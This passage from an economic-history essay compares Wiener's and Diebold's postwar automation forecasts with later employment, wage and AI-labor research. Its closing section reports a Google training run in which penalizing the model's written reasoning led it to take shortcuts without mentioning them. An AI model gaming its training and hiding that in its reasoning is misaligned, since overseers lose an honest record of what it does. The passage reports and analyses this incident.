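| Wiener: critical unemployment | 1959–1969, "under any condition" | 6.8% in 1958, 5.5% in 1959 and 1960, 6.7% in 1961, 3.5% in 1969 | Wrong |
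| Wiener: large-scale industrial unemployment | Within two years, if war forced industry to replace mobilized workers | Korean War: 5.3% in 1950, 3.3% in 1951, 3.0% in 1952, 2.9% in 1953 | Failed a partial test |
| Wiener: a slump worse than the 1930s | No date; if owners pursued quick profits | 24.9% in 1933; the highest annual rate from 1950 to 2025 was 9.7%, in 1982 | Has not happened |
| Wiener: a "decade or more of ruin and despair" | Reported August 1950; if the country misused the machines | No depression in the 1950s or 1960s | Wrong for those decades |
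| Diebold: slow adoption | From 1952 | About 16,000 US computers by the mid-1960s | Right |
| Diebold: a smaller share of work in factories, more in services | No fixed date | Factories had about 28% of nonfarm payroll jobs in 1960, 25% in 1970 and 8% in 2025 | Right |
| Diebold: working weeks in the low thirties | Some industries | About 30 hours in retail, still about 40 in factories | Partly right |
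| Diebold: instrument and control sales near or above $3 billion | 1970 | The official category for instruments also included cameras and watches | Not scored |
| Diebold: dictation by machine | 1970 | Dictation software reached ordinary buyers in the 1990s | Wrong date |
| Diebold: videophones commonplace | 1969 | AT&T's commercial service opened in 1970 and failed | Wrong date |
| Diebold: control of the weather | Soon | Cloud seeding has only modest, local effects | Wrong |

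The retail figure makes Diebold's forecast look a little more accurate than it was, because it reflects the large number of part-time jobs in shops more than a shorter week for full-time staff. According to The American Interest, which reports the videophone and weather forecasts, he also thought a three-day week was a distinct possibility, though not soon.

### The crisis due by 1969

The forecast that Wiener put a date on was wrong by a wide margin. Even in 1961, a bad year, unemployment was only about a quarter of the 1933 rate. By 1969 factories employed roughly 3 million more people than in 1960.

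Some readers who commented on *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* argued that events had not refuted Wiener, because machines had so far replaced mostly human limbs and had not yet devalued the human brain. One of them could find no specific date in Wiener's writings, but Wiener's letter to Reuther gives one for factories that he thought engineers could already design. The defense is stronger for his undated claim that an average person would have nothing to sell once machines could do all routine mental work, because no economy has yet met that condition.

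The Korean War only partly tested the two-year version of Wiener's forecast. Time reported that he expected the crisis after a third world war, and the Korean War was much smaller than that. The US armed forces grew from about 1.5 million people to about 3.6 million, compared with some 12 million at the end of the Second World War. Industry made no concentrated effort to build automatic factories during the Korean War, so the main cause in his forecast was missing. Unemployment rose to 5.5 percent in 1954, after the fighting ended, but fell back to 4.4 percent the next year.

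Wiener's forecast of ruin and despair was conditional. In the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* article reprinted by Afflictor, he said that the machines might bring useful leisure if people used them wisely. But in a letter the year before, he had told Reuther that the crisis was bound to come under any condition, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the country avoided the slump by using the machines well.

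### What the 1966 commission found

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5.0 percent. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, the rate was 3.8 percent (Conversable Economist, 2014). Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), explained both the earlier unemployment and the recovery by the growth of total demand.

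The commission reasoned that production must grow by about 3 percent a year to keep unemployment steady if output per hour rises by 2 percent, the labor force grows by 1 percent and working hours stay the same. From 1953 to 1960, production grew by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

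Companies kept installing computers in the early 1960s, but unemployment still fell once spending grew fast enough, which is strong evidence against Wiener's forecast for the period. Military spending on Vietnam helped push unemployment lower, but the commission's chairman attributed much of the earlier fall to tax cuts and other fiscal measures that began in 1964.

The commission also concluded that technology was changing faster than before, but without a sharp break from the past. One of its studies, of 20 major innovations, found that the average time from a basic discovery to the first commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Another, of 12 innovations in four industries, found that it then took 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. Diebold was right to expect firms to take years over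 such changes, although discoveries were reaching commercial use sooner.

Reuther was a member of the commission and signed its report. He and four others added a comment that the report lacked urgency, although they agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically solvable. The commission recommended an income floor for families and, to begin with, about 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find other work. It had rejected the idea that an automation crisis was approaching, but its program required much more public planning than Diebold had thought necessary in 1955.

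### The survey of 36 industries

The best-known evidence for slow adoption is a survey of 36 large industries. The American Interest credits it to the commission, but the Labor Department had carried it out earlier, in 1964, for a different presidential committee. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updated the survey in *Technological trends in major American industries* (1966).

According to an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, the department saw no likelihood of computers coming into use in 16 of the 36 industries over the next decade. Another six could use them only in their offices. The remaining 14 might use them to control production, but eight of these, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized. That left six where computers might take over less mechanized production. The 36 industries together accounted for almost half of civilian employment.

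The survey recorded expectations about computers, not what later happened. The American Interest goes too far when it describes the 16 industries as unlikely to have any automation, since a transfer line can automate much work without a computer. The survey still supports Diebold's view that the technology would suit some industries long before others.

The same essay reports a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees in ten agencies. Over three years, computers displaced 1,628 of them. The agencies reassigned 77 percent of those displaced at the same level, and no more than 2 percent, or about 33 people, lost their jobs. Diebold had said careful employers could do this, though the federal agencies were growing and so had other posts to offer.

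The essay dismissed Diebold's book *Beyond Automation* as "overblown" and objected to its theme that technological change was accelerating, because nobody had a good way to measure this. Diebold was more cautious about adoption in his congressional testimony than in some of his speeches. His forecasts of videophones and weather control were among his less cautious ones.

### Factory jobs, wages and new work

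National unemployment rates hide large differences between groups. The commission reported that coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. In 1964, unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8 percent, about twice the rate for white workers. The Labor Department's projections implied that nonwhite unemployment in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate if nonwhite workers kept only their existing share of each occupation.

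The big fall in factory employment came later than either man's main forecasts. Manufacturing jobs peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, according to official payroll figures. They had fallen to about 17.3 million by 2000 and 11.5 million by early 2010, roughly 8 million below the peak. The number has recovered somewhat since but was still below 13 million in 2025.

Automation was only one cause of the loss of factory jobs. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price, 2016) estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. According to The American Interest, some economists attribute most of the lost factory jobs to trade and outsourcing.

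In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 to isolate the effect of robots. Areas with more of the industries that were adopting robots were more exposed. They used robot adoption in Europe to separate advances in the technology from local American conditions. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and lowered wages by 0.42 percent. These losses are real, but far smaller than those of the 1930s.

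*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the same two economists, measured what Wiener and Diebold could only guess at, whether new work appears as fast as machines take over old work. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent, nearly canceling the loss. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.70 percent a year, while new tasks added only 0.35 percent. The paper infers these effects from changes in labor's share of each industry's income, so the numbers are less direct than a count of jobs. They suggest that Diebold's optimism fitted the first four postwar decades well and the next three much less well.

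New work kept appearing. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) traced new job titles through the Census Bureau's occupational indexes from 1940 to 2018. About 60 percent of people employed in 2018 did kinds of work that the indexes had added since 1940. Much of the new work before 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but after 1980 it was mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A displaced machine operator without a degree could usually find work, but often at lower pay.

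Wiener was more accurate about which tasks were vulnerable. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) combined government descriptions of occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that rapidly computerizing industries moved away from routine work faster than others, in offices as well as in factories. Routine work is close to what Wiener meant by "judgments of a low level".

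Wiener's argument about wages also looks stronger when applied to particular groups of workers. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. They attributed between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to falling relative wages among groups that had specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Employers still hired men without a high school diploma, so Wiener was wrong that such people would have nothing to sell, but these men earned about 15 percent less in real terms than their counterparts had in 1980.

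The unemployment rate may also understate the damage because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. One commenter on the retrospective about Wiener pointed out that the share of American men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent. But the fall by itself is weak evidence for technological unemployment, because more men had become students or lived long enough to retire, and many more women had taken jobs.

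### Did the machines remove the work?

Resnikoff disputes an assumption that Wiener and Diebold shared, that automation reduces the human labor a job requires. In the University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he says that postwar changes described as automation often intensified work instead. Sometimes an employer dismissed a few people and made the rest work harder, and sometimes more people ended up doing the job. His main example is the office computer, which manufacturers sold as a way to save labor but at first required more clerical workers.

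The employment figures are consistent with this. The United States had 10.7 million clerical workers in 1964, and the Labor Department expected 14.6 million by 1975. Banks and insurers were also handling more business, so that growth does not prove that computers created more work than they removed. Some offices also shrank after they installed a computer. Resnikoff's evidence is strongest against the assumption that a new machine must save labor because its maker or buyer calls it automation.

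Jacobin's *The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers* also argues that if machines were rapidly replacing people, output per worker should be rising quickly, but its growth has been below average. This is a good argument against rapid replacement across the whole economy. It is less persuasive about factories, where The American Interest puts productivity growth since the 1960s at close to 3 percent a year.

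Neither Diebold nor Wiener measured the burden of more intense work in his forecast. Unemployment counts leave out a worker who keeps her job but has to tend twice as many machines. If some of the higher output comes from her extra effort, output figures also overstate what the machines have saved.

### AI and young workers

Generative AI has reopened the question for office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, including software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to employment in the least exposed ones. A revision later that year put the decline at 16 percent. Employment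 of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose.

The researchers controlled for firm-wide changes, so a general hiring freeze at some companies does not easily explain the result. The result also held when they left out technology firms. But they did not observe which employers had replaced tasks with AI, and other changes could have affected junior workers in these occupations more than senior ones. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

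Other studies found little effect on workers overall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee, 2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before the release.

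In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic reported a similar combination in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they did find tentative signs that employers had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

These results can all be true, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labor force. If employers keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners, national unemployment may barely move. Diebold expected firms to avoid mass layoffs this way, and the congressional subcommittee worried in 1955 about the harm to newcomers. Diebold's remedy, better education, is less reassuring here because many of the young people in the most exposed jobs already have degrees. The studies cover only the first few years of the technology, and mostly systems much weaker than those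 of late 2026, so they cannot show whether Wiener's forecast, which had no date, was right.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Wiener's warning about machine purposes had no date and is harder to score, but a recent training accident fits it closely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run with a penalty meant to stop an AI model from taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

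The engineers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also rewarded the model for not writing about them. This is the same kind of error as in Wiener's bottle factory. In the Google case, the faulty goal also damaged the information that supervisors would use to discover the fault. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

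The accident supports Wiener's claim that a system can learn to satisfy the goal its makers actually set at the expense of the one they intended. It does not show that the model wanted to deceive anyone. Samuel could fairly reply that the behavior followed from what people had put into the training process, and Diebold could fairly reply that people were responsible for it. The accident was also not the irreversible disaster Wiener feared, since it happened in a training run and Google could measure the effect. A single accident also cannot establish how often such errors occur or how many go unnoticed.
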